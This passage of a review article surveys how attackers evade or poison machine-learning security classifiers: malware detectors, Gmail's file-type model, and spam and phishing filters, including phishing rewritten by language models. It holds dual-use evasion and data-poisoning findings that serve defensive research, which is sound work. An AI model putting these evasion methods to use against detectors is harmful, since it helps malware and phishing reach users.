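EMBER was also an old target, trained on data from 2018 or earlier. The successor from Joyce and colleagues caught 97.6% of the unaltered family collection. Košťál and Jureček retrained one attack program against this newer detector and still had relatively little success. Both detectors use decision trees and have the same narrow task, so neither of these factors explains the large difference between them. The newer detector has more recent training data, more files and more features, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

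*Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Hrdonka and Jureček, 2026) tested a version of the MalConv neural network on 160 malicious Linux files. The network detected 155 of them before the attack. An automated search with access to the network's confidence then got 105 of those 155 past it, an evasion rate of 67.74%. The network still detected 50 of the 160 files, or 31%.

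The researchers repeated the attack with different kinds of edit to find out what the network relied on. Small changes to the program's instructions never succeeded. Three other groups of edits, which changed different parts of the file, succeeded 50% to 65% of the time. The added content mattered far more than its position. Adding random data succeeded only 4% of the time, while adding text from harmless programs succeeded about 67% of the time. The small effect of position fits MalConv's design, which keeps a filter's strongest response wherever it occurs in the file. The results also suggest that the network had learned to treat certain text as a sign of a harmless program, even when the text did not affect what the program did.

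The Linux network was trained on only 882 files, whereas Raff and colleagues trained the original MalConv on 400,000 and later on two million. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* cites earlier evidence that such attacks work less well on models with large training sets, so 67.74% may overstate the weakness of a well-trained network. Hrdonka and Jureček designed their edits to preserve the files' behaviour but left fuller tests of whether the files still run to future work. They also list earlier attacks on MalConv with success rates from 8.4% to almost 100%. Those studies used different files and attacks, and their results vary too widely for any single figure to represent MalConv's robustness.

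### Corrupting the training data

An attacker can also weaken a detector before deployment through data poisoning, which means getting wrongly labelled files into its training data. Košťál and Jureček simulated a company that collects new files and labels them with an existing classifier. If that classifier mislabels altered malware as benign, the malware enters the training data with that label, and the new detector learns to accept similar files.

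They trained 99 detectors on each collection, varying how much altered malware they added and what share of it was mislabelled. Without poisoning, 26.1% of a separate set of altered files evaded the detector trained on the family collection. When mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, 92.8% did. The detector's F1 score on ordinary files, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, was 0.996 in both cases, so testing only on ordinary files would not have revealed the problem.

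Wrong labels caused the damage. When all the added malware was labeled correctly, evasion generally fell below its starting rate, which is the effect adversarial training aims for. Evasion also generally fell when 10% of the labels were wrong, but it rose when 20% or more were wrong.

The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% probably depends partly on the collection. The family collection contains only 17 families with many similar files, and a detector trained on it caught 27.5% of the malware in the type collection. On the more varied type collection, 72.9% of altered files evaded the detector even without poisoning, so the rate had less room to rise.

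The experiment also assumes that the mislabelled files reach the training data. Joyce and colleagues made this less likely by checking antivirus verdicts again at least 30 days after a file first appeared. Every product had missed 6,315 malicious files at first, and a trainer who relied on those first verdicts would have labelled them all benign. The drawback is that the newest malware reaches the training data late.

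### One classifier and a whole product

An antivirus product rarely depends on a single static model. It may compare files with signatures (patterns from known malware), run suspicious programs in isolation, and check a file's reputation, such as who signed it and how many other computers have it. If three independent layers each missed 30% of files altered to evade detection, 0.3³, or 2.7%, would get past all three.

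The layers of a real detector are not independent. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that checks each file against about 2,700 public signatures, then applies MalConv and EMBER, and finally analyses the program's behaviour in a simulated version of Windows. It stops at the first alarm. This combination was more robust than single models to attacks on static detectors because the attacks left traces that matched new signatures, not because of the behavioural analysis. The attacks also stopped some other signatures from matching. Some attacks lowered the behavioural model's score, although in theory they should not have affected it.

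Raff and colleagues point out that behavioural analysis also needs a lot of computing power and that some malware changes its behaviour when it detects the analysis. Sometimes the analysis fails to run. Ponte and colleagues found it better to let through files that no layer could analyse, because blocking them caused many more false alarms.

Tests on commercial antivirus engines have produced much lower evasion rates than tests on EMBER. Kozák and colleagues altered malware until it evaded EMBER or the attack ran out of edits, then tried the results on MalConv and on eight leading antivirus engines through VirusTotal. They compared their own attack, which learned from EMBER's verdicts, with an existing attack and with random edits:

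| Attack | Evaded EMBER | Evaded MalConv | Average for eight engines | Range across engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned attack of Kozák and colleagues | 53.84% | 11.41% | 2.31% | 0.41–3.96% |
| Existing learned attack | 76.12% | 60.1% | 2.61% | 0.41–7.76% |
| Random edits | 36.88% | 7.65% | 11.65% | 2.15–34.48% |

Random edits did worst against EMBER and best against the commercial engines. The existing learned attack also worked well against MalConv, but training to evade EMBER apparently helped neither learned attack much against the commercial engines. Even against EMBER, the learned attack of Kozák and colleagues generalised poorly to new files. It evaded EMBER with 90.38% of the files that the researchers used to choose its settings, but only 53.84% of new ones.

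For the commercial engines, these attacks were static, because nobody had adjusted the files in response to the engines' verdicts. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that the engines would withstand an adaptive attacker. Košťál and Jureček cite much higher evasion rates reported by the developers of two attack programs. One, the existing attack in the table, reached 32% to 48% against commercial engines. The other, a more recent program, evaded two commercial products 92.63% and 98.52% of the time. These tests covered different products and files, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from adapting to the target.

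Košťál and Jureček also submitted their own altered files to the roughly 70 engines on VirusTotal. Most of the ten engines they selected from a recent ranking of top products resisted well, but a few did not, and some of the remaining engines were highly vulnerable. An average over all engines would hide these differences, which matter because an attacker needs to evade only the product the victim uses.

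A VirusTotal scan is also only a partial test of that product. Košťál and Jureček warn that VirusTotal's engines may use different settings from the versions customers install, for example without behavioural analysis in the cloud. An installed product could therefore catch files that its VirusTotal engine misses. Reputation checks might also help catch altered files, since a freshly altered file is new to every computer. But Raff and colleagues note that most organisations already have programs not seen elsewhere, so a product that blocked every unfamiliar file would also block legitimate software.

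## How malware detectors are hardened, and whether it holds

The most common way to harden a malware detector is adversarial training, in which developers attack the detector while they train it and teach it to classify the altered files correctly. Researchers write this as a minimum-maximum problem:

min_θ E [ max_{x′ ∈ Δ(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x is a training file's features, y is its correct label, and f_θ is the detector with parameters θ. The loss L is a number that grows as the detector's answer moves further from the correct label, and Δ(x) is the set of altered versions that an attacker may produce. The inner part searches this set for the version with the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the parameters to minimize the loss on these worst versions, averaged (E) over the training data. Suppose a malicious file has a loss of 0.1, and three permitted alterations raise it to 0.3,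 0.9 and 2.0. The detector trains on the third, and the search then repeats because the adjusted detector will have a different weak point.

In practice nobody can search all of Δ(x), so developers train on the worst version that a particular attack finds. Δ(x) is also only their estimate of what attackers can do. Adversarial training offers no assurance against an attacker who searches better or makes changes outside the set.

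### When adversarial training helps

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors to find out when adversarial training works. The results depended heavily on the type of model. A linear model gives each feature one fixed weight, so it is hard to adjust for altered malware without also changing its verdicts on other apps. When the training attack could change 100 features, the linear model's F1 score on ordinary apps fell from 86.1% to 72.6%. A neural network trained against the same attack, with a limit of 50 changes, improved slightly from 88.9% to 89.7%.

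Training on realistic examples, which respect the constraints on working apps, reduced accuracy on ordinary apps the least. But the robustness it added could be very specific to the attack used in training. Bostani and colleagues, who measured only the robustness gained through hardening, found that a neural network trained on one realistic white-box attack gained 63.6% against that attack and 0.3% against another realistic attack. Training on a feature-space attack produced gains of 59.3% against the first attack and 48.4% against the second.

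Those detectors read 10,000 features. With only 379 features, a network trained on a realistic black-box attack gained 84.8% against that attack and 86.0% against the white-box one. Bostani and colleagues think that a training attack can expose more of the weak points in a small feature space. This gives some support to the idea that restricting a model's input makes it easier to defend. But the smaller set made the original network less accurate, lowering its F1 score from 88.9% to 82.8%.

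Small changes to the training could greatly affect robustness. One decision tree withstood 58.1% of attacks when the training attack could change 50 features, 18.8% when it could change 55 and 49.2% when it could change 60. Some of this variation may be chance, since Bostani and colleagues recommend that studies this large fix the random seed instead of repeating every run.

They also warn against comparing hardened detectors without considering how robust each one was beforehand. If a detector withstood R_v percent of attacks before hardening and R_h percent afterwards, its relative gain is

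100 × (R_h − R_v) / (100 − R_v)

A detector that improves from 80% to 90% and one that improves from 20% to 60% have both made half of the possible improvement. Another common mistake is to treat a white-box attack as the worst case. In most of the comparisons on the larger feature set, neural networks hardened with one feature-space attack did worse against the black-box attack, which could make different edits.

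### A defence that withstood 15 attacks

PAD-SMA, a defence for Android malware detectors, pairs a detector with a second model that flags apps that seem to have been altered. Its developers trained both models against a mixture of attacks. In earlier tests, its accuracy stayed above 83.45% against each of 15 gradient-based attacks that could change any number of features.

In *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked PAD-SMA and seven other models with full knowledge of each. The features were yes-or-no facts, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. Gradient-based attacks produce fractions, which researchers then have to round to yes or no, and crude rounding can make a defence look strong. One standard attack succeeded against PAD-SMA 8.25% of the time with the better of two older rounding methods, and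 36.82% of the time with a more careful one. An attack designed specifically for yes-or-no features did much better:

| Detector | Attack success, at most 10 changes | At most 50 changes | No limit | False positive rate without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended neural network | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 3.13% |
| AT-rFGSM, trained against one attack | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 6.45% |
| AT-MaxMA, trained against a mixture of attacks | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 9.61% |
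| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 10.43% |

In the figures for PAD-SMA, an app counts as malicious whenever its second model flags it. Four other defences also added a model to spot altered apps but did not use adversarial training, and the attack evaded each of them more than 90% of the time with at most ten changes.

Adversarial training made the attacker change more features of an app. The median successful attack changed four to get past the undefended network and 30 to get past AT-MaxMA. But the hardened models also flagged two to three times as many harmless apps as the undefended network did, which may account for some of their extra robustness.

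PAD-SMA also did much worse against attackers who adapted to its second model. An attacker who ignored that model got 3.32% of the malware through, compared with 94.56% for one who adapted to it.

### Whether attackers face a limit on changes

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that changes to a photograph are usually limited because a person might notice them, but that this reason doesn't apply to malware. A malicious file with 1,000 changed bytes is just as dangerous if it still does the same harm.

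Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran their attack in feature space, however, and did not test whether apps with the altered features would run. Their success rates when changes were unlimited therefore probably overstate what real malware could achieve.

A limit of ten features is hard to justify too, because a single piece of added code can add several features. With up to 50 changes, the attack still succeeded between 65% and 92% of the time against the three hardened models. The attack therefore works against these defences even when the number of changes is limited, though this assumes an attacker who has full knowledge and can change individual features.

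### When attackers gain new kinds of change

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, tested hardening against changes drawn from real programs. Their attack adds code fragments from harmless apps to malware and learns by trial and error which ones to add. In the black-box tests, it had access only to the detector's verdict, not its score. Within 20 queries per file, it got an average of 78.8% of the malware past seven Android detectors, across many combinations of target detector and the detector used for training the attack. When the attack had trained on a detector of the same design as its target, it succeeded 96.6% of the time. A small feature set gave little protection by itself, since the attack succeeded 92.5% of the time against detectors with 379 features and 98.8% against those with 10,000.

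The researchers then hardened the detectors over 15 rounds with a white-box version of the attack. In each round, a new attacker learned to evade the current detector, and the researchers added its successful files to the training data. Afterwards, this kind of learned attack succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, and a second white-box attack succeeded 16.3% of the time. When McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors with the second attack instead, it still succeeded 35.6% of the time, and the learned attack succeeded 62.4% of the time. They attribute the difference to variety, because the second attack kept reusing a small group of fragments.

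Results varied widely by detector. After the detectors were hardened with the learned attack, the other attack succeeded 3.7% of the time against a random forest (a collection of decision trees) but 51.2% against one neural network. These rates cover only malware that all seven detectors had caught beforehand. Hardening also lowered the average F1 score on ordinary apps from 80.4% to 74.8% in the first month of testing.

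The low rates depended on the attacker using the same fragments as the defender. McFadden and colleagues hardened another set of detectors with only half of the available fragments. Attackers restricted to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but attackers with the full collection succeeded 91.3% of the time. In the formula's terms, Δ(x) had grown beyond the set the detectors trained on, and real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the changes a defender trained on.

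### Monotone detectors

Many attacks add harmless features to a malicious file until they outweigh the malicious ones. This cannot work against a monotone detector, because adding content to a file never lowers its score. Formally, the score f satisfies f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever every feature in x′ is at least as large as the same feature in x.

Suppose a simple detector adds three points if an app sends text messages and two if it reads the contact list. It subtracts one point for each feature common in harmless apps, and it raises an alarm at four points or more. A malicious app with both suspicious features scores five. If its author adds two harmless features, the score falls to three and the app gets through. A monotone version can't subtract points, so the malicious app still scores five.

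The drawback is that harmless features can no longer lower a legitimate app's score. A legitimate messaging app might have the same two suspicious features as well as three harmless ones. The original detector would give it two points and let it through, but the monotone detector would give it five and raise a false alarm. Raising the threshold to six would prevent the false alarm but also let the malware through.

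*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that monotonicity lowered an early malware detector's detection rate over time by 13%. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) describes a more flexible approach, in which developers apply monotonicity only to chosen features and can reverse its direction. For instance, they can require an account's score to fall as its follower count rises, so an attacker who wants to use that feature to lower the score has to buy followers.

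The guarantee also fails if an attacker can lower the values of the features the detector reads. Some of EMBER's features are proportions, such as the share of a file made up of a particular byte, and adding other content lowers them. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) tested Windows detectors against eight black-box attacks, with a one-minute limit for each. With EMBER's features, a monotone neural network resisted all eight attacks on 71.5% of files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

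Gimenez and colleagues then chose 40 features that are difficult to reduce without the malware's source code. The monotone network now resisted every attack, as their proof requires, but it was much worse at separating malware from harmless files than an ordinary network using the same features. It scored 69.0%, compared with 89.9% for the ordinary network, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. An ordinary random forest scored 94.6% and resisted the attacks on 98.5% of files. The forest has no guarantee of robustness, and one minute is a short time for an attack, but its result suggests that the choice of features provided much of the robustness.

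A further proof by Gimenez and colleagues shows that any detector that withstands a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone detector with suitably transformed features, which suggests that the loss of accuracy is avoidable in principle. Finding that transformation is difficult. The team built a system that learns one from examples of attacks. It scored 93.0% for separation and resisted the attacks on 96.0% of files, but its robustness is again limited to the kinds of change in its training examples.

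Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, report a monotone Android detector that avoids the usual loss of accuracy. Many detectors add together the contributions of all features, so enough harmless ones can cancel a malicious one. Their detector, MalSets, calculates a list of numbers for each feature and keeps the largest value in each position:

r_j(S) = max_{s ∈ S} φ_j(s)

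S is the set of features in the app, and φ_j(s) is the *j*th number for feature *s*. The detector multiplies each r_j by a non-negative weight and adds the results to get a score. Adding a feature can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, so it can't lower the score.

Earlier monotone detectors also ignored any feature outside their fixed vocabulary. This was a serious handicap, because 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. MalSets uses a general text model from OpenAI to turn each feature's name into numbers, so it can use new features. MalSets therefore has a narrow task but relies on a component with much broader training.

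Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. None of five attacks evaded it, even when they could add up to 100 code fragments and one had full access to the detector. This result follows from the detector's mathematics, so the tests mainly checked that it worked as designed. Attackers can also remove or disguise features, which the researchers consider feasible but did not test.

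### What a certificate covers

A detector has certified robustness if a proof shows that no change in a stated set can alter its verdict. Unlike a test, which covers only the attacks that researchers try, the proof also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, provided they use only those changes. Under Gimenez and colleagues' definition, if a malicious program reaches the alarm threshold, every version an attacker can make with the permitted edits must reach it too. The guarantee does not cover malware that the detector missed from the start, or versions made with edits outside the set.

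Another way to get a certificate is randomised smoothing, in which a detector classifies many randomly altered copies of a file and takes a majority vote. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for malware that removes features and adds noise. To see how removing features can give a guarantee, suppose each copy keeps each feature with a probability of 10%, and 80% of the copies are classified as malicious. If an attacker changes three features, about 27% of the copies (1 − 0.9³) will contain at least one of them. Even if all those verdicts switched to benign, about 53% would remain malicious, so the majority would hold. With four changed features, up to 34% of the verdicts could switch, which might leave only 46% malicious, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

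Gimenez and colleagues argue that guarantees against small changes suit malware poorly. They also note that an earlier smoothing method for Windows malware significantly reduced accuracy. A monotone detector's guarantee covers changes of any size, but only if they do not reduce any feature. Both kinds of guarantee benefit from a narrow task, because developers must define exactly which changes are permitted and which verdict must stay the same.

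### Gmail's file-type model

Nasr and colleagues studied Magika, a Google model that identifies file types, such as PDF documents or Windows programs. Magika doesn't detect malware itself, but Gmail uses it to route attachments to scanners that specialise in their file type. If Magika misidentifies a malicious file, the file may go to a scanner that can't recognise the threat.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published the model, and Gmail was using the same version, so the researchers could carry out a white-box attack. They tested seven common file formats and made only changes that kept the files valid. When they changed 13 bytes, Magika misidentified 90% of the files.

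With Google's permission, the researchers demonstrated the complete attack by sending a malicious PDF to a Gmail account they controlled. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and they also had to get around Gmail's other checks on file types, so the 90% figure is not the share of malware that would have got through Gmail.

Adversarial training worked poorly for Magika. Training it against ten changed bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training it against 15 lowered accuracy to below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than it was trained against succeeded almost every time. Nasr and colleagues abandoned the method because even a small loss of accuracy would affect millions of users.

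Google instead deployed a version that scrambles the input with a secret key before the model processes it. The model learns to recognise file types in the scrambled data, but an attacker without the key can't easily build a close copy of the model to practise on. Against this version, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

The fall from 90% to 20% does not measure the effect of the key alone, because the first attacker had the actual model and the second had to prepare the attack on imitations. Retraining the model and keeping the new version private was enough to reduce success to 35% for an attacker who had one imitation and changed ten bytes. Attackers who trained many imitations regained most of their earlier success, but the secret key made that strategy much less effective.

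Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still evade the new model with full access to it, or by testing a very large number of altered files against it. Google can keep the key on its own servers, but a company that installs its detector on customers' computers would have a harder time keeping such a key secret.

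## Spam and phishing filters

Gmail's file-type model only decides which scanner receives an attachment. To recognise spam (unwanted bulk email) and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), a mail service also has to judge the text of the message. A sender can change that text more easily than a malware writer can change a program, because adding a sentence or picking a synonym won't stop an email from working.

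### A filter that adds up words

A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind of spam filter in the early 2000s, treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence:

log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The left side is the log-odds that the message is spam. The filter starts from the prior log-odds, which depend only on the fraction of mail that is spam. It then adds a log-likelihood ratio for each word, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter is called "naive" because it treats words as occurring independently within each kind of mail.

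In an example with invented numbers, the filter blocks a message if the odds of spam are at least 9 to 1, which is a log-odds of 2.20.

| Evidence | Spam | Legitimate mail | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior: share of all mail | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | +0.41 |
| Contains "prize" | 8% | 0.4% | 20 | +3.00 |
| Contains "claim" | 6% | 1% | 6 | +1.79 |
| Contains "meeting" | 1% | 5% | 1/5 | −1.61 |
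| Contains "attached" | 2% | 8% | 1/4 | −1.39 |
| Contains "Thursday" | 1% | 3% | 1/3 | −1.10 |

A message with only "prize" and "claim" has a total of about 5.2, or odds of 180 to 1 that it is spam, so the filter blocks it. If the sender adds the three office words, the total falls to 1.1, or odds of 3 to 1, and the message gets through. The suspicious words still count as much as before, but the harmless ones offset most of their weight, and the filter doesn't check whether a meeting on Thursday has anything to do with the prize.

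As with malware, a monotone filter would stop harmless words from lowering the score, at the cost of more false alarms.

### Good words

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it took to get spam past a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. Both add up a weight for each word, but the maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression, sets all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May 2004.

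The table shows how many words would get half of the blocked spam through and how many test messages the attacker had to send to find them.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best list made without feedback from the filter | 112 words | 149 words |
| Quicker search with feedback | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Thorough search with feedback | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

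Random dictionary words backfired. Spammers had already padded so many messages with them that they had become a sign of spam.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when not under attack, but attackers with feedback could evade it more easily. It relied heavily on a few features, and its strongest sign of legitimate mail could alone move a typical blocked message 63% of the way to being accepted, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Training it to use smaller weights forced attackers to add 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

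Lowd and Meek calculated these word counts from average weights instead of sending altered spam through the filters. They also set the false positive rate at 10%, partly because volunteers had mislabelled some of the mail. That rate is far too high for most users, and at 5% the filters were even easier to evade.

A separate experiment tested retraining on actual messages. The researchers added words to each spam message until it got through or they had added 100 words. With words from the thorough search, naive Bayes blocked 87.2% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked 99.9% less. They then retrained both filters with altered spam in the training data. Afterwards, each filter blocked altered spam about as well as it had originally blocked unaltered spam.

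That recovery probably overstates the benefit of retraining, because the attacker kept using the old word lists instead of searching for new ones against the retrained filters. Lowd and Meek also used the test data to choose how much weight to give the altered messages in retraining. They write that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words.

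### A word counter and a small language model

A model that reads words in context might be harder to fool than one that counts them. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (Ahmed and Pourmoafi, 2026) compares the two approaches. The word-counting model is logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs, with less weight on those that appear in many emails. The other is DistilBERT, a small neural language model that learned from general text before the researchers trained it to recognise phishing. Both are narrow classifiers in their task and output, although DistilBERT's earlier training was broad.

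The researchers combined six public collections into a set of 82,255 emails, slightly more than half of them phishing. They tested both models on ordinary emails and on 275 manipulated ones. Other researchers had made the manipulated emails in 2023 with four programs that replace words or alter characters.

| | Logistic regression | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing missed | 1.3% | 1.2% |
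| Ordinary legitimate mail flagged | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Manipulated phishing missed | 21 of 163 (12.9%) | 15 of 163 (9.2%) |
| Manipulated legitimate mail flagged | 78 of 112 (69.6%) | 85 of 112 (75.9%) |
| Accuracy on all manipulated mail | 64.0% | 63.6% |

Reading words in context gave DistilBERT no clear advantage over logistic regression. Their error counts on the manipulated emails differed by one, and a filter that flagged every email would have been 59.3% accurate. DistilBERT missed slightly less phishing but flagged more legitimate mail. Their errors only partly overlapped. Both models misclassified 75 emails, while logistic regression alone misclassified another 24 and DistilBERT alone another 25.

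The drop in accuracy is weak evidence of how the models would perform against attackers. Most of the errors were false alarms on altered legitimate mail, which a phisher has little reason to produce. Ahmed and Pourmoafi give no results for the same 275 emails before manipulation, and the emails came from a different collection, so unfamiliar mail may explain part of the drop. The attack was also static, since nobody tailored the changes to these two models. The results combine all four programs, so they do not show which kind of change reduced accuracy most.

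### Correcting the text first

Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, tested a defence that corrects misspellings and splits words that have been run together before the classifier reads an email. Four attack programs with full access to the classifier altered characters in 498 phishing emails, but they did not take this cleaning into account. The researchers then cleaned the emails that had evaded detection, classified them again, and reported the results for each attack separately.

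The following rates are for a small neural network. They cover only phishing emails that the network caught before the attack, and are based on the assumption that it would still catch the emails on which the attack failed.

| Kind of attack | Standard cleaning: evaded before cleaning | Evaded after cleaning | With spelling correction: evaded before cleaning | Evaded after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
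| General character changes | 69.1% | 56.5% | 94.7% | 10.6% |
| Simulated typing errors | 6.1% | 5.7% | 11.7% | 5.5% |
| Character changes that keep the meaning similar | 60.2% | 35.2% | 93.8% | 34.7% |
| The researchers' own mixture | 60.0% | 46.7% | 87.8% | 9.7% |

Spelling correction greatly reduced the final evasion rate for two attacks and barely changed it for the others. Before correction, the network trained on corrected text was easier to evade, probably because it had seen fewer misspellings in training. Its robustness therefore depends on the correction step, and an attacker who adapted to that step might evade the network much more often than these attacks did.

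The attack that best survived correction changed more than half of the words in an average email. Kulal and colleagues did not test whether such emails would still fool anyone, so 34.7% is an upper limit on the share of working phishing emails that would get through.

On ordinary mail, correction also raised the network's false positive rate from about 3.6% to 5.5%, though the network caught 93.1% of phishing instead of 90.1%. These figures may be too favourable, because all the legitimate mail came from one company, Enron, between 1997 and 2002, while the phishing dated from 2005 onwards. A classifier could do well partly by recognising Enron's mail, just as some malware detectors learned to recognise Microsoft's files.

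### Phishing written by language models

Phishing emails written by a language model contain few spelling errors for a spelling corrector to fix. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that they are also closer in wording to legitimate mail than older phishing emails are.

Attackers can get more phishing past a detector by rewriting the whole message than by adding text to it. In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors* (2026), a detector caught 99.7% of unaltered phishing messages. Adding text got 0.7% to 3.8% of the messages past it, depending on where the text was added, and rewriting them with a language model got 11.7% past.

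The largest comparison is a survey by Chen, Wu and colleagues, also called *SoK* but separate from the study of program code mentioned earlier. They tested ten phishing detectors, five from academic research and five from industry, without retraining them. Nine of the ten did worse on phishing written by language models than on phishing written by people. SecureNet, the best on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

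The human-written and machine-written messages came from different collections, so authorship may not explain the whole drop. Chen and colleagues therefore also rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways. SecureNet scored 0.74 when the rewriting mainly replaced words with synonyms, but 0.46 when a language model could rewrite more freely. ScamLLM, another detector, fell from 0.57 to 0.01. The missed messages tended to contain fewer of the explicit cues that text filters detect, though their purpose had not changed.

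Results also depended on which language model wrote the phishing. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the messages that a DeepSeek model wrote from the same instructions, while a decision-tree detector caught 87.8%. Yet both scored about 0.20 overall, so the decision-tree detector must also have flagged far more legitimate mail.

Kulal and colleagues got much better results on machine-written phishing. Their neural network with spelling correction caught all 88 emails they tested, though that was a small sample. They had started with about 300, but many were unconvincing because the language models' safeguards limited their output.

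Having to persuade a reader may not limit attackers much if they use a language model. Chen and colleagues cite an industry report that up to 54% of recipients clicked in AI-assisted phishing campaigns, compared with about 12% in traditional ones. Using a model to rewrite a message so that it gets past a filter could therefore also make it more convincing, whereas garbled spelling might make people suspicious.

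### What surrounds the text classifier

A mail service also uses evidence other than a message's wording. Three standards help it check the sender. SPF lets a domain's owner list the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature that shows which domain signed the message and whether anyone has altered it since. DMARC checks these results against the sender's address that the reader sees and specifies how the receiving service should handle mismatches. Google warns that Gmail may send unauthenticated messages to spam. But authentication shows only which domain a message came from, so a criminal can pass these checks by sending mail from their own domain.

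A sender's reputation is based on what it has done before. Google's *Learn how Gmail blocks your messages* explains that Gmail may block an email because its words resemble spam or because its sender has a history of sending spam. User reports form part of that history, and Clean Email, which sells inbox software, quotes Google as calling them "key to this filtering process". Leave Me Alone, another inbox software company, reports that Google advises senders to keep spam complaints below 0.1% of messages and to avoid reaching 0.3%. Reputation is less useful when an attacker has taken over a trusted person's account, and complaints arrive only after some people have received the message.

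According to ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, an older news report, Gmail also compares links with known suspicious addresses and can warn users when they click. Gmail delayed fewer than 0.05% of messages for closer examination. *Profiler* (2022) gives checks on links, attachments and authentication as reasons commercial services outperform the detectors in published research.

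*Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested three complete filters and three text classifiers on 600 phishing emails, before and after a language model rewrote the emails to avoid detection. The filters included Proofpoint, a commercial email security product, and SpamAssassin, a free filter that combines many tests.

| System | Original phishing missed | Rewritten phishing missed | Legitimate mail flagged, of 600 |
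|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 (1.8%) | 117 (19.5%) | 27 |
| Proofpoint | 8 (1.3%) | 95 (15.8%) | 42 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 (4.0%) | 135 (22.5%) | 26 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 (5.5%) | 182 (30.3%) | 41 |
| Support vector machine | 45 (7.5%) | 179 (29.8%) | 58 |
| Logistic regression | 31 (5.2%) | 140 (23.3%) | 46 |

The complete filters caught more of the rewritten phishing emails than the text classifiers did, but SpamAssassin was only slightly better than logistic regression. General models in the study also missed more phishing emails after rewriting. The researchers sent the emails to Gmail themselves, so Gmail's information about senders and links was probably less useful than in a real campaign. The test may therefore understate how much protection this information provides.

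### What a 99.9% figure can show

In an article for Google, Kumaran (2022) writes that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware before it reaches users' inboxes. The figure describes the whole service, so we can't tell from it how much the text classifier contributes. A provider could measure that by testing the classifier with the other signals switched off.

A high overall block rate can also hide a poor result against skilled attackers. Suppose 600,000 of every million messages Gmail receives are malicious or unwanted, in line with ITPro's report that 50% to 70% of its incoming mail is spam. Suppose also that 6,000 of those 600,000 are carefully rewritten phishing messages, and that Gmail misses 10% of these but blocks the rest of the unwanted mail. It would let through 600 phishing messages and still block 99.9% of unwanted mail.

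It is also unclear what the 99.9% figure measures. ITPro describes it as accuracy, which would normally include correct decisions about legitimate mail, whereas Kumaran describes it as the share of bad mail blocked. A provider also can't count missed spam it doesn't know about, and users don't report every message.

### What the narrow task contributes

A narrow text classifier has no instructions for an email to override. It also has plenty of labelled examples to learn from, because users label mail whenever they report spam, and this makes retraining practical. Afane and colleagues found that training on rewritten phishing emails raised the accuracy of their three text classifiers on such emails by about 10% to 13%. As in Lowd and Meek's experiment, though, the classifiers were tested on the same kind of change they had trained on.

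A text filter accepts almost as wide a range of input as a chatbot, so its narrow task does not protect it the way a restricted input format might.

Authentication, reputation, link checks and user reports help because a sender can't change them by rewording a message. A service could combine these signals with the verdict of either a narrow classifier or a general model. If Gmail blocks a well-written phishing email because it links to a known malicious site, that is evidence that link checking works, but not that narrow classifiers are robust.

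A large mail service sees more complaints and more of each sender's history, which helps its filter, but attackers also have more to gain from finding its weaknesses. Lowd and Meek considered it reasonable for a spammer to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails through, while even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

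## Intrusion detection

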